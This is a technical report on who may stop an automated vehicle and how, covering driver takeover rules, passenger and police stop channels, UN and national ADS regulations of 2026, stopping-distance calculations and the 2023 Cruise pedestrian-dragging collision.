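# Combining driver control, police access and emergency stopping in automated vehicles

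## The parties who may need to stop an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software can do all the driving for at least part of a trip. Many people can have good reason to stop one, and each of them needs a stop channel, which is a way for a person or system to make the vehicle stop, such as a pedal, a hand signal or a command sent over a mobile network. In an ordinary car, nearly all of these channels depend on the driver, who brakes when an officer raises a hand and decides whether to listen when a passenger shouts. When there is no driver, engineers and officials have to decide in advance whose signal stops the car and what the car does next.

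An invented case shows why that is hard. A woman is riding in a driverless taxi at night. At a red light, a man who has followed her from a bar starts hitting the window, and she wants the car to leave as soon as the light changes. As it pulls away, someone in a reflective jacket steps into the road ahead and raises a palm. This may be a police officer protecting an injured cyclist beyond the junction, or a friend of the man at the window. The car must not hit the person either way, but it is unclear how long it should wait and whether it may drive around them. The passenger knows about the man, the person in the jacket knows whether there is a cyclist, and the car's sensors detect a pedestrian with one arm up. A human driver would weigh all this in a second or two, possibly badly, and would be responsible for the result.

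### Who is able to take control

ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, by the roles of the human and the machine. For stopping a vehicle, the relevant difference between the levels is whether a human can take over.

Up to Level 2 there is always a driver. The system may steer and hold the speed, but the driver must watch the road and supervise, and is still the driver even if they fail to do so. At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task, but a person on board must be ready to take over promptly when alerted by a "request to intervene". If that person does not respond, the vehicle may fall back on a crude measure such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures without human help, but only under stated conditions, and at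 Level 5 those conditions no longer apply. A Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle may therefore carry only passengers, or nobody.

The automation level applies to the feature in use, and one car can have several features at different levels. An owner might drive to the motorway by hand, switch on a Level 3 feature in heavy traffic, and later send the same car off empty if it has a Level 4 feature. A stop channel that relies on someone pressing the brake pedal works when the owner is driving but not when the car is empty. The rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 make a simpler distinction. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the technology vendor AUTOCRYPT, they separate features that need a "fallback user", a person who can resume control on request, from features that do not.

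### The basic terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, at Levels 3 to 5. Level 2 driver assistance is not an ADS, however capable it seems. *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reprints the standard definitions. It is published by the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the US and Canadian officials who administer vehicle law. Under these definitions, the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A passenger has no role in operating the vehicle. So a passenger who picks a new address stays within the usual role, but one who presses "stop" intervenes in the driving, and the designer has to decide how far that intervention can go.

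The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built a feature, such as certain streets in daylight and without snow. When a vehicle is about to leave that domain, the ADS itself may need to stop it.

The vehicle then tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The UN rules call this a "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance to those rules, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a vehicle at a full stop with its parking brake on, and lists the lane, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot as possible end points. Because the term does not specify where the vehicle stops, two narrower terms are used for the location, and either kind of stop can do harm in the wrong circumstances. A stop in path is a controlled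 stop in the current lane or path of travel. A pull-over is a stop outside the active lanes, which the vehicle reaches by continuing to a suitable place.

In this report, the operator is the company that runs a driverless fleet and is responsible for it on the road. In the SAE vocabulary, however, to "operate" a vehicle means to drive it, so the ADS operates a robotaxi. The nearest term for the company in the ISO and SAE taxonomy is "dispatching entity", the body that checks a vehicle, engages its ADS and puts it into service. Several firms may share that work, so an officer who telephones "the company" may reach a contractor who can see the car but cannot control it.

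Remote driving means steering and braking a vehicle from a distance in real time. Remote assistance means giving the ADS advice or permission from a distance while the ADS keeps driving. For example, a person might permit the ADS to pass a parked lorry, but the ADS still determines whether and how to do so.

Remote assistance is usually defined as help for a trip to continue. BSI (2023), the British standards body, expressly excludes from it the driving task, the fallback after a failure and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Under that definition, a worker who sees smoke in the cabin and orders an emergency stop is not providing remote assistance, so the operator must give the worker that power separately. The UN text does not settle what remote assistance covers. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support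 for Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of a proposal to amend the text. A second proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would at least clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean support for an ADS that continues to perform the whole driving task.

### What each party knows

A driver, if there is one, knows their own condition and intentions, and can feel chest pain before any sensor outside the body detects it. A passenger knows what is happening in the cabin, such as an illness, a smell of burning or a threat from another rider, and knows if a child has been left on the pavement. But a passenger may know little about the traffic behind, and may ask for a stop where stopping is dangerous.

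Police officers may know of reasons to stop a vehicle that it cannot detect, such as a collapsed bridge around the bend or a warrant for a passenger. The COPS Office (2025), the community policing office of the US Department of Justice, described a white paper it published with the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. The researchers surveyed 378 members of police and other first responder agencies, and held focus groups and interviews. They concluded that responders must be able to recognise a driverless vehicle at once, know how to signal it to stop, and be sure that it will stay still. Participants doubted whether a vehicle would identify an officer in the roadway and respond properly. One wanted officers who direct traffic to learn what the vehicle is trying to sense from them, and another expected that traffic direction might one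 day need standard equipment and gestures. These views do not show how often vehicles misread officers.

The work of fire and ambulance crews overlaps with that of the police, but they need different things when a vehicle stops. They may have to reach a trapped person, keep a lane clear for a hose, or work beside a high-voltage battery. A vehicle that stops and then creeps forward can be worse for them than one that never stopped, because someone may already be leaning into it.

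The operator monitors its whole fleet, so it can notice that the same software fault has appeared in forty cars, which no one at the roadside could know. It also holds the trip record and perhaps a cabin camera feed, but its information about any one street is second-hand and delayed. A public authority, such as a city's emergency management office, knows about whole areas. It may know that a wildfire will reach a district in two hours or that an evacuation route must stay open, but it usually knows nothing about an individual car or who is in it.

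The ADS detects nearby objects faster and in more detail than the other parties, and it may be the only one able to detect that one of its sensors has just failed. It is poor at judging identity and motive. In the taxi scene, it can measure the distance to the raised palm very precisely, but that distance does not show whether the palm belongs to an officer.

### Four questions for every channel

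Each party has different information, so each may need its own channel for stopping the vehicle. These channels can be compared by asking four questions.

The channel's authority is the set of commands it may give. These may include a stop, a pull-over, an order to leave an area, or immobilisation, which keeps a stopped vehicle from moving again until an authorised party releases it. The channel's reach is the number of vehicles one command can affect. Two further questions are how the vehicle or the operator verifies the sender, and who may release the vehicle to move again.

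People tend to overlook the question of when a stop ends, because an officer waves a human driver on. An automated driving system that has stopped for a raised palm needs a rule for when it may leave. If it must wait for the same person to wave it on, a prankster can strand it by walking away. If it can end the stop on its own, an officer cannot count on it to stay.

The table gives initial answers, with "Open" marking a choice that the nature of the channel does not settle. A manual override lets a person at the vehicle switch off the ADS and move or secure the vehicle by hand. A zone directive is an official order for automated vehicles to leave or avoid a marked area for a set time; California law calls it an emergency geofencing message.

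| Channel | What it may command | Vehicles reached | How the sender is verified | Who may release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pedals and wheel | Any manoeuvre, since the driver takes over | One | Presence in the driver's seat | The driver |
| Passenger's stop control | Open | One | Presence in the cabin | Open |
| Police hand signal, lights or siren | A stop or pull-over | Every vehicle that detects it | Mostly by appearance | Open |
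| Manual override | ADS off; vehicle moved or secured by hand | One | Open | Open |
| Command through the operator | Open | One, or the whole fleet | Open | Open |
| Zone directive | Leave or avoid an area | Every automated vehicle that receives it | Open | The authority, or the end of the set time |
| Direct remote disabling by police or owner | Immobilisation | One or many | Open | Open |
| Decision of the ADS | Minimal risk condition | One, or many if they share a fault | No outside sender | Open |

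### Why one universal stop button fails

Giving everyone the same stop button would be simpler. Factories do something close to this by placing a large red switch beside a machine, which anyone may press without proving who they are. People can find the switch in a panic, and learning to use it takes a minute. It works in a factory because a halted machine is usually safe and because malicious strangers are not normally nearby.

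Neither condition holds on the road. If the button is on the outside of the taxi, any officer or bystander can reach it, but so can an attacker at the window, who could then hold the car in place without breaking the glass. That would be abuse, meaning deliberate use against the purpose of the design. The button could also be misused, meaning used wrongly through misunderstanding. For example, a pedestrian might press it believing that it summons the car.

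Guarding the stop button with a code, a key or a call to the operator delays the stop. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a ten-second check lets it travel roughly 140 metres, too far to protect an injured cyclist in its path. The check also excludes the people with the best information, such as a passenger who smells smoke but has no police credentials.

The right level of checking for a stop command depends on how many cars the command can stop, so one moderate level for everyone would not work. Suppose that one command in a thousand is false, whether mistaken or malicious. On a channel that reaches one car, a thousand commands will wrongly stop one car. On a channel that halts a fleet of 500, they will cause 500 wrongful stops. To cause only one, the fleet channel would need a false-command rate of one in 500,000. Even that calculation ignores how stranded cars block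 one another and the traffic behind them. Checks that suit a passenger's stop button would therefore be reckless for a fleet command, which needs checks so strict that they would be absurd on the button.

Several channels with different powers avoid this problem, but two of them can conflict, as they do in the taxi scene, so the designer must rank their commands.

### Services and rules in late 2026

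Driverless services already carry the public, and the rules for them are arriving piecemeal. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade body, reported in early 2025 that driverless vehicles had covered more than 44 million miles on US public roads. The COPS Office repeats this figure, which is now well out of date. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for ADS on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the rules consist of two parallel texts: a UN Regulation, now numbered 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and a global technical regulation, number 26, which countries write into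 their own law.

Neither text binds anyone automatically. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected entry into force roughly one month away, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a longer timetable for the UN Regulation. The Regulation is adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, so the earliest date is about 30 January 2027. The global technical regulation depends on national action. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country runs its own process and may decline the text if it gives its reasons in writing.

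Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer will therefore have to make much of the argument that a given stop channel is safe. The UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the texts, with final drafts due by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

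National and regional rules also apply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, and California has its own rules. China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, and it requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes while coming to a stop if the user fails to take over.

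## Choosing what the vehicle does when told to stop

Before designers build any button or signal, they have to decide what the vehicle should do when told to stop. The lane-change requirement in China's standard answers this question for Level 3 cars. "Stop" can mean braking fully at once or driving another mile to a service area. If nobody defines it in advance, the passenger, the officer and the engineer may each expect something different from the same command.

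### The range of responses

Hard braking is the fastest response, and it is appropriate when a person or object is in the vehicle's path. The ADS usually does this without a command, as part of ordinary collision avoidance. Hard braking puts the driver behind at risk, as well as people in the cabin, who may be unbelted or reaching for a bag. It is a poor default for commands sent from outside the vehicle because the sender can rarely see how close the car behind is.

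A stop in path takes longer because the vehicle brakes at a moderate rate. It suits emergencies in which it is dangerous to keep moving, such as when a door has swung open, the steering is failing or the sensors can no longer detect the surroundings. The stopped vehicle then blocks a live lane, which is more dangerous on a fast road. A driver approaching it at 30 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 43 m to stop. At 65 mph the same driver needs about 149 m, and fog, a crest or a lorry in front can easily hide the stopped vehicle at that distance.

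Pulling over is appropriate for most police stops, when a passenger feels sick, or when a fault leaves the vehicle able to detect its surroundings and steer. This keeps the lane open, but the vehicle has to keep driving until it reaches the roadside, perhaps across a cycle lane and towards a kerb where people are standing. It also has to rely on sensors and software that may be the reason for stopping.

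Sometimes nowhere nearby is safe to stop. A car in a tunnel or on a level crossing should drive on to a safer place, and so should the taxi with a man hitting its window. Driving on creates a new danger, because other people may misread it. An officer following the car cannot tell whether it is looking for somewhere to stop or ignoring the order, and a passenger who wants to get out may feel trapped. Slowing down, switching on the hazard lights and announcing where the car intends to stop would all help.

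Immobilisation comes last because it starts only once the vehicle has stopped. Fire crews need it before they reach under a car, and police may need it at a crime scene. But an immobilised vehicle cannot leave when floodwater rises, and it may block the next ambulance.

Emergency work requires vehicles to move out of the way as well as to stop. Proposed guidance to the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives examples of instructions that a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, might issue. They include "pull over", "stop after collision", "give way" and "move out of way". A vehicle that can only be told to stop would fail to follow some of these. A vehicle that moves on command can hurt anyone beside or beneath it, so its surroundings need to be checked first.

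### How far the vehicle travels first

If a vehicle brakes at a constant rate, its stopping time is its speed divided by the deceleration, and its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the time but quadruples the distance.

The table assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² for a controlled stop and 8 m/s², roughly what good tyres achieve on a dry road, for hard braking. The pull-over rows assume that the vehicle holds its speed until it must brake for the chosen place. The 4 m/s² figure is a working assumption and should not be read as a legal limit on braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the final amendments, the same figure appears as a deceleration threshold in a table of the UN's global technical regulation, next to an entry on fallback.

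| Response | From 30 mph | From 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking at 8 m/s² | 1.7 s, 11 m | 3.6 s, 53 m |
| Stop in path at 4 m/s² | 3.4 s, 22 m | 7.3 s, 106 m |
| Stop in path after a 2 s check of the command | 5.4 s, 49 m | 9.3 s, 164 m |
| Pull-over to a place 150 m ahead | 13 s, 150 m | – |
| Pull-over to a place 800 m ahead | – | 31 s, 800 m |

A two-second check adds about 58 m to the stopping distance at 65 mph and 27 m at 30 mph. The delay at 30 mph is in one respect worse, because the added distance exceeds the whole braking distance. A car that waits for the check is still doing 30 mph when it reaches the point where it would have stopped without the check. On the motorway, a car delayed at 65 mph has slowed to about 48 mph by the equivalent point.

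Designers can recover some of this distance by having the car brake gently during the check. If a car travelling at 65 mph slows at 1 m/s² for those two seconds, it stops 16 m sooner than if it had held its speed until the check ended. If a false command then fails the check, the car has lost about 4 mph, which the occupants may barely notice.

For a pull-over, the same check adds almost no delay, because the operator can verify the sender during the 13 or 31 seconds that the vehicle has to keep driving anyway. A designer can therefore require stronger proof for a pull-over than for a stop in path without slowing the response. The pull-over times in the table are calculated, though, and real ones depend on traffic and parked cars. The best-documented pull-over in the public record, which should not have begun at all, lasted about seven seconds and covered about 6 m.

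### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove forward with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines into one.

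The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph and threw her back into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second later. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact.

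The car stayed at rest for about a twentieth of a second. At 1.83 seconds it began to pull over, because its collision detection had classified the impact as a side collision, and the software was designed to clear the lane after one. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car had also miscalculated its location and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling over would therefore have achieved very little even if the collision had been minor.

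The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. A front wheel started to spin 3.8 seconds after the impact, as her trapped body resisted the car's motion. Two seconds later the wheel slip put the system into a degraded mode, and the car stopped at 8.8 seconds. Without that mode it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). The system never recognised that a person was under the car, although her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its side cameras throughout.

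A specification that uses a term such as "immediate" needs to state a deceleration. The investigators described the degraded mode as triggering an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that it actually slowed the car gradually, over three seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² from 7.7 mph takes less than a second.

Cruise paid for both reports, and Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports give the most favourable picture possible. These ties are a good reason to doubt the more flattering passages, such as the claim that the accident would not have happened if not for the Nissan's driver. They are a weaker reason to doubt the sequence of stop, restart and dragging, because a company would not invent something so damaging to itself.

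Koopman argues that after detecting a collision, a car should stay where it is, wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it. In this case the wait need not have been long, because remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over.

A connection to a remote worker might not have been enough to save her. The first video that the car sent was a three-second clip of the collision, and Cruise initially graded the crash as minor based on what its remote assistance centre had reported. A rule that let the car move as soon as a worker came on the line would therefore be too weak. The car must stay where it is until someone confirms that nobody is touching it or lying under it. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews at the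 scene used the car's communication link to ask that it be kept still so that they could free her.

Cruise's remedy was also to keep the car stationary. According to NHTSA, the company recalled software in 950 vehicles because, after some collisions, it could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The UN's draft global regulation goes further. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes it as requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance objects that this wording relies on an agent being nearby, although response times vary widely across the country.

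The objection has some force. On a rural road at night, a car that may move only with an officer's permission could sit in a live lane for an hour after hitting a deer. But letting the car move without permission would bring back the behaviour that injured the woman in San Francisco. It would be better to let other people give permission too, such as a trained remote worker who has a clear view around and beneath the car.

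Koopman also suggests why the car was so quick to move. Cruise had faced months of public criticism because its stranded cars were blocking traffic, and he thinks this pressure could have shaped the design. If he is right, an effort to keep stopped cars from blocking traffic contributed to a far worse harm when this car moved. The evidence is circumstantial, since neither investigation covered the safety engineering decisions.

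### Reports of stops that caused harm

The criticism of stranded cars was based on real incidents. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) gathered public accounts of trouble caused by automated vehicles stopping or reacting to people in other ways. They argue that the minimal risk condition protects against collisions but does little to protect others who need the road. They sorted the incidents by the part of the driving system that seemed to be at fault: perception (detecting and interpreting the scene), planning (deciding what to do) or control (carrying it out).

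Several of the cases show how a stop can do harm. In 2023 about ten robotaxis halted together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the roadway. City transport officials reported repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes that held up buses and streetcars. In Austin, vehicles that pulled over in severe weather still partly blocked traffic, in one instance at a ramp. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, cars stopped where they were and other drivers had to swerve around them. In 2026 a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance in Austin.

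The collection is weak evidence of how often this happens. Tandon and colleagues state no method for choosing the incidents. They call their sample small and not comprehensive but say it aims to be representative, which nobody can check without a selection method. Five of the 11 entries in their table come from a single hearing of a California legislative committee in April 2024. Some entries describe one event and others a recurring pattern, and one concerns a food delivery robot. No entry gives the number of trips or stops that went well. Reporters are also more likely to cover a stop that blocks a fire engine than one that prevents a crash, because a prevented crash usually leaves nothing to report.

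The sorting has problems too. Seven of the 11 entries carry two labels, and the labels are based on short public accounts, without the vehicles' logs. In four entries, the damage or alarm came from the vehicle moving. In one, a car edged forward after police had pulled it over. In another, a car drove away from officers during a stop, and in a third, cars drove through emergency scenes. The fourth is the Cruise collision, which the paper's discussion attributes to a "sudden stop" that caused more harm. This conflicts with the investigators' timeline, because the car was right to stop and did the additional damage when it pulled over.

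With those corrections, the incidents support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A stopped car can block a road that someone urgently needs, but a car that moves too soon can injure someone. A designer who reacts only to the blocked-road incidents will build a car that moves too readily to clear the lane.

### What the UN rules require of a stop

The UN rules leave most of this choice to the manufacturer. They specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed guidance, not how it gets there or where it ends up. In April 2026 the drafting group was ready to omit any explanation of this point because it had not fully explored how the fallback would differ between features with and without a fallback user, and it preferred not to speculate. A later proposal restored most of the explanation, but such guidance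 creates no new obligations.

Other duties narrow the choice a little. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, the draft global regulation would also require vehicles to react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. A car that stops in its lane after a fault may therefore meet the requirement for a stable stop but breach the one on traffic disruption.

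Whether it does so depends on how "unreasonable" is interpreted. A British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would make clear that normal interaction with traffic is allowed even when other road users must adjust their speed. Its examples include joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. These examples of everyday driving do little to help an engineer who needs to know whether a robotaxi may block a bus lane for four minutes after a sensor fails.

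The general standard of performance helps somewhat more. UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The Cruise car clearly fell short, since Exponent itself conceded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Closer cases will be harder to judge. Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which rarely agree on regulation, both complain that the standard lacks an objective measure.

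There is also a gap in what manufacturers must report once their vehicles are in service. The draft rules required them to report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. In an April 2026 drafting paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE observed that this requirement does not cover a vehicle that reaches that condition in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define. The requirement also does not cover conflicts that arise on the way to the stop.

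A car that stopped on a level crossing with its parking brake on would therefore count as a success under that heading, as long as no train hit it. An injury like the one in San Francisco would still be reportable, because the draft also covers events that lead to medical attention. But near misses would not be recorded, and a manufacturer could learn from them where its vehicles stop badly.

Consumer Reports asks that any American reporting scheme record whether the system began a minimal risk manoeuvre, whether remote assistance was involved, and the miles driven, so that rates can be calculated. This would be an improvement, but the records would still not show where the car stopped. Operators can themselves log the stopping position, the lane, the time until the car moved again and anyone it blocked.

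### From emergency to response

Since the rules do not specify the response, the designer needs a procedure for choosing it. The procedure proposed here orders the questions by urgency, and the first one answered "yes" determines the response.

1. Is the vehicle about to hit someone or something? Brake as hard as necessary, whatever other commands are in force.
2. Has it just hit something, or could a person be touching it or lying under it? Stop in path and stay there until someone has confirmed that movement is safe.
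3. Does movement itself create the danger, or has the vehicle lost the ability to see or steer? Stop in path.
4. Would the people on board or nearby be in greater danger at every stopping place within reach than on the road ahead? Drive on to a safer place, at reduced speed and with a clear signal that the vehicle has received the command.
5. Does someone with authority need the space that the vehicle occupies? Check around it, then move out of the way.
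6. In all other cases, pull over.

The collision question comes second so that a car that has struck something cannot pull over just because it classes the impact as minor, as the Cruise car did. The drawback is that some cars will block a lane after hitting a traffic cone until a remote worker has checked them. A few emergencies, such as a fire under the bonnet or an approaching train, justify an exception, but a person should make that decision if there is time to reach one.

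Speed and surroundings change the answer for several common emergencies.

| Emergency | City street, about 30 mph | Motorway, about 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Door open or steering failing | Stop in path | Stop in path, with hazard lights on from the first moment of braking |
| Collision just detected | Stop in path, stay stopped | The same, and ask police to protect the lane |
| Smoke in the cabin | Nearest kerb within a few seconds, otherwise stop in path | Hard shoulder if the car can still reach it, because passengers who step into a live lane may die there |
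| Passenger taken ill | Pull over where an ambulance can reach the car | Drive on to the next exit or service area |
| Attacker outside the car | Drive on to a lit, staffed place | Drive on |
| Police signal from behind | Pull over | Hard shoulder or next exit |
| One sensor lost, others working | Pull over slowly | Reduce speed, then pull over |
| Ambulance needs the lane | Check around the car, then move aside | Check around the car, then move aside |

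Pulling over and driving on both need a time limit, or a car that finds no suitable place to stop will keep looking while the emergency gets worse. At 30 mph, a car travels about 270 m in 20 seconds, and on most city streets it will pass a side road or a gap at the kerb in that distance. At 65 mph, it travels about 870 m in 30 seconds, which is enough to reach a hard shoulder but often not an exit. If there is smoke in the cabin, the limit should be much shorter, and the car should stop in its lane when time runs out. If a passenger feels faint, the car can reasonably search again when the limit expires.

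## Controls for drivers and passengers

A person inside a car can stop only that car, so a designer can let them do it with very little checking. Some check is still necessary, because a knee can knock the steering wheel and a child can press a button. The right check depends mainly on whether anyone on board is able to drive.

### How a driver takes over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in detail how a driver takes back control from one kind of Level 3 feature, the automated lane keeping system. This feature steers and controls speed within a lane at up to 130 km/h. It works only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic with a physical barrier. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

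The regulation distinguishes between overriding the system, which gives the driver's input priority while the system stays on, and deactivating it, which turns it off and leaves the driver in charge. A driver can override the system by braking harder than it does. Braking turns the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise, the system stays on and keeps steering, and a firm press of the pedal also triggers a request to take over.

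A frightened driver can stop the car using only a foot, but must also use a hand to end automated driving. This makes sense at motorway speed because, if the system switched off at the first touch of the brake, nobody would be steering while the driver reached for the wheel. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 m every second.

The regulation sets stricter conditions on the other controls. Turning the wheel overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which varies with whether the driver seems attentive. A camera might check, for example, that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The system must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when it switches off, for instance by having the switch on the wheel.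 Manufacturers may let the accelerator override the system's speed, but not in a way that would make the system break the regulation's other requirements.

In some situations the system can delay or limit a takeover. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may postpone switching off until the risk of collision has gone. It may also reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. For example, a driver might wake from a doze and steer towards a lorry in the next lane.

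The system assesses the risk using sensors that may themselves be at fault. If it brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, with a lorry close behind, the driver may be right to accelerate and the system may still resist. The regulation does not resolve this conflict, but leaves manufacturers to demonstrate their approach to the technical service, the body that tests the vehicle for approval. For a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, manufacturers may use different rules for override and deactivation if they declare them and the technical service assesses them.

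A system that limits takeovers in this way should at least give more weight to the driver's braking than to acceleration or steering. Unwanted acceleration makes most collisions worse. Unwanted braking can cause a rear-end collision, but it also slows the car, which usually makes any other collision less severe.

When the system switches off, it must not hand over to a lesser function that continues to steer or hold the speed. Otherwise, a driver might think they have full control while a lane-centring feature is still moving the wheel. Automatic emergency braking and similar protections stay on.

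### When the driver does not respond

Sometimes the system starts the handover instead of the driver. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, an early American report by Marinik, Bishop and colleagues (2014), repeated a NHTSA definition under which the driver of a Level 3 car would have a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". Regulation 157 instead sets out a sequence of timed steps.

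The system starts with a visual warning and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds, it must escalate the warning and include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a tug on the seat belt. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not normally stop. If the driver still has not taken over, the system begins an automatic stop, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request began, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once.

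A driver who is looking at the road can take over sooner by gripping the wheel. During a takeover request or an automatic stop, the system may switch off as soon as it detects the grip and confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver does not have to steer, brake or find a switch.

During the stop, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², the rate used in the controlled-stop calculations above. It may brake harder for a very short time, for instance to jolt a sleeping driver awake, or after a severe failure. At 4.0 m/s², a stop from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 163 m. A car that holds its speed for the ten seconds before the stop travels another 361 m.

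The system must choose the stopping place that minimises risk in the circumstances. Features approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so they can reach a hard shoulder if there is one. They normally have to wait at least three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before beginning a lane change, which gives traffic behind time to notice the hazard lights. A slower feature that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane.

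If the driver faints, the ten-second takeover warning is only part of the delay before the automatic stop. The system may count a driver as available if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking and a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Once it no longer has two recent signs, it can warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it requests a takeover. A driver who fainted just after blinking could therefore be unconscious for 55 seconds before the automatic stop began. At a steady 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 km in that time, then another 163 m while braking.

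Manufacturers can make their systems faster than this, because the regulation lets a system classify a driver as unavailable at any time. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unfastening the belt triggers a takeover request directly. But the stop can begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request, and the regulation sets no deadline for it. This long delay is tolerable only because the system keeps driving competently while the driver is unconscious, and it would be indefensible in a car that the driver was steering by hand.

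When the car has stopped, the system turns itself off and leaves the hazard lights on. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the vehicle has been through a new start cycle. The regulators have since adopted new wording on the system's status after a restart, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025).

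This rule prevents the car from pulling away while a paramedic is leaning through the window, and it lets a person look around before deciding to move. It relies on someone in the driver's seat to provide the manual input, and a robotaxi has nobody to do that.

### Drivers who fall ill at the wheel

An unconscious driver is much more dangerous in a car without automated driving. Since 2016, Japan has had a design guideline for an Emergency Driving Stop System, which brakes the vehicle after the driver suddenly becomes ill. In an undated overview, *ドライバー異常時対応システムについて*, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) attributes 200 to 300 accidents a year to drivers who become incapacitated.

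An emergency stop can start when the driver presses a button, when a passenger presses a separate one, or when a sensor detects signs such as a slumped posture, closed eyes or a lack of steering. A vehicle may have any combination of the three. Hino fitted both kinds of button to a coach that went on sale in 2018. According to ABC magazine (2018), the driver or a tour guide could reach a switch near the driver's seat, and passengers had switches above the front row on both sides. Pressing one started gradual braking, set off a buzzer and flashing red lights inside, and sounded the horn and flashed the brake and hazard lights outside.

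How long the vehicle must wait before it begins an emergency stop depends on what triggered the stop. Under MLIT's revised design guideline, *ドライバー異常時対応システム（減速停止型）基本設計書* (2020), the vehicle must in principle wait at least 3.2 seconds after a passenger presses the button or a sensor detects an illness. During that time it warns the driver, who can cancel the stop. The wait is optional when the driver pressed the button, on the assumption that the driver meant to do so. MLIT explained the difference when it announced the original guideline in *世界初！「ドライバー異常時対応システム」のガイドラインを策定しました* (2016), saying that sensors can be wrong and passengers may play pranks.

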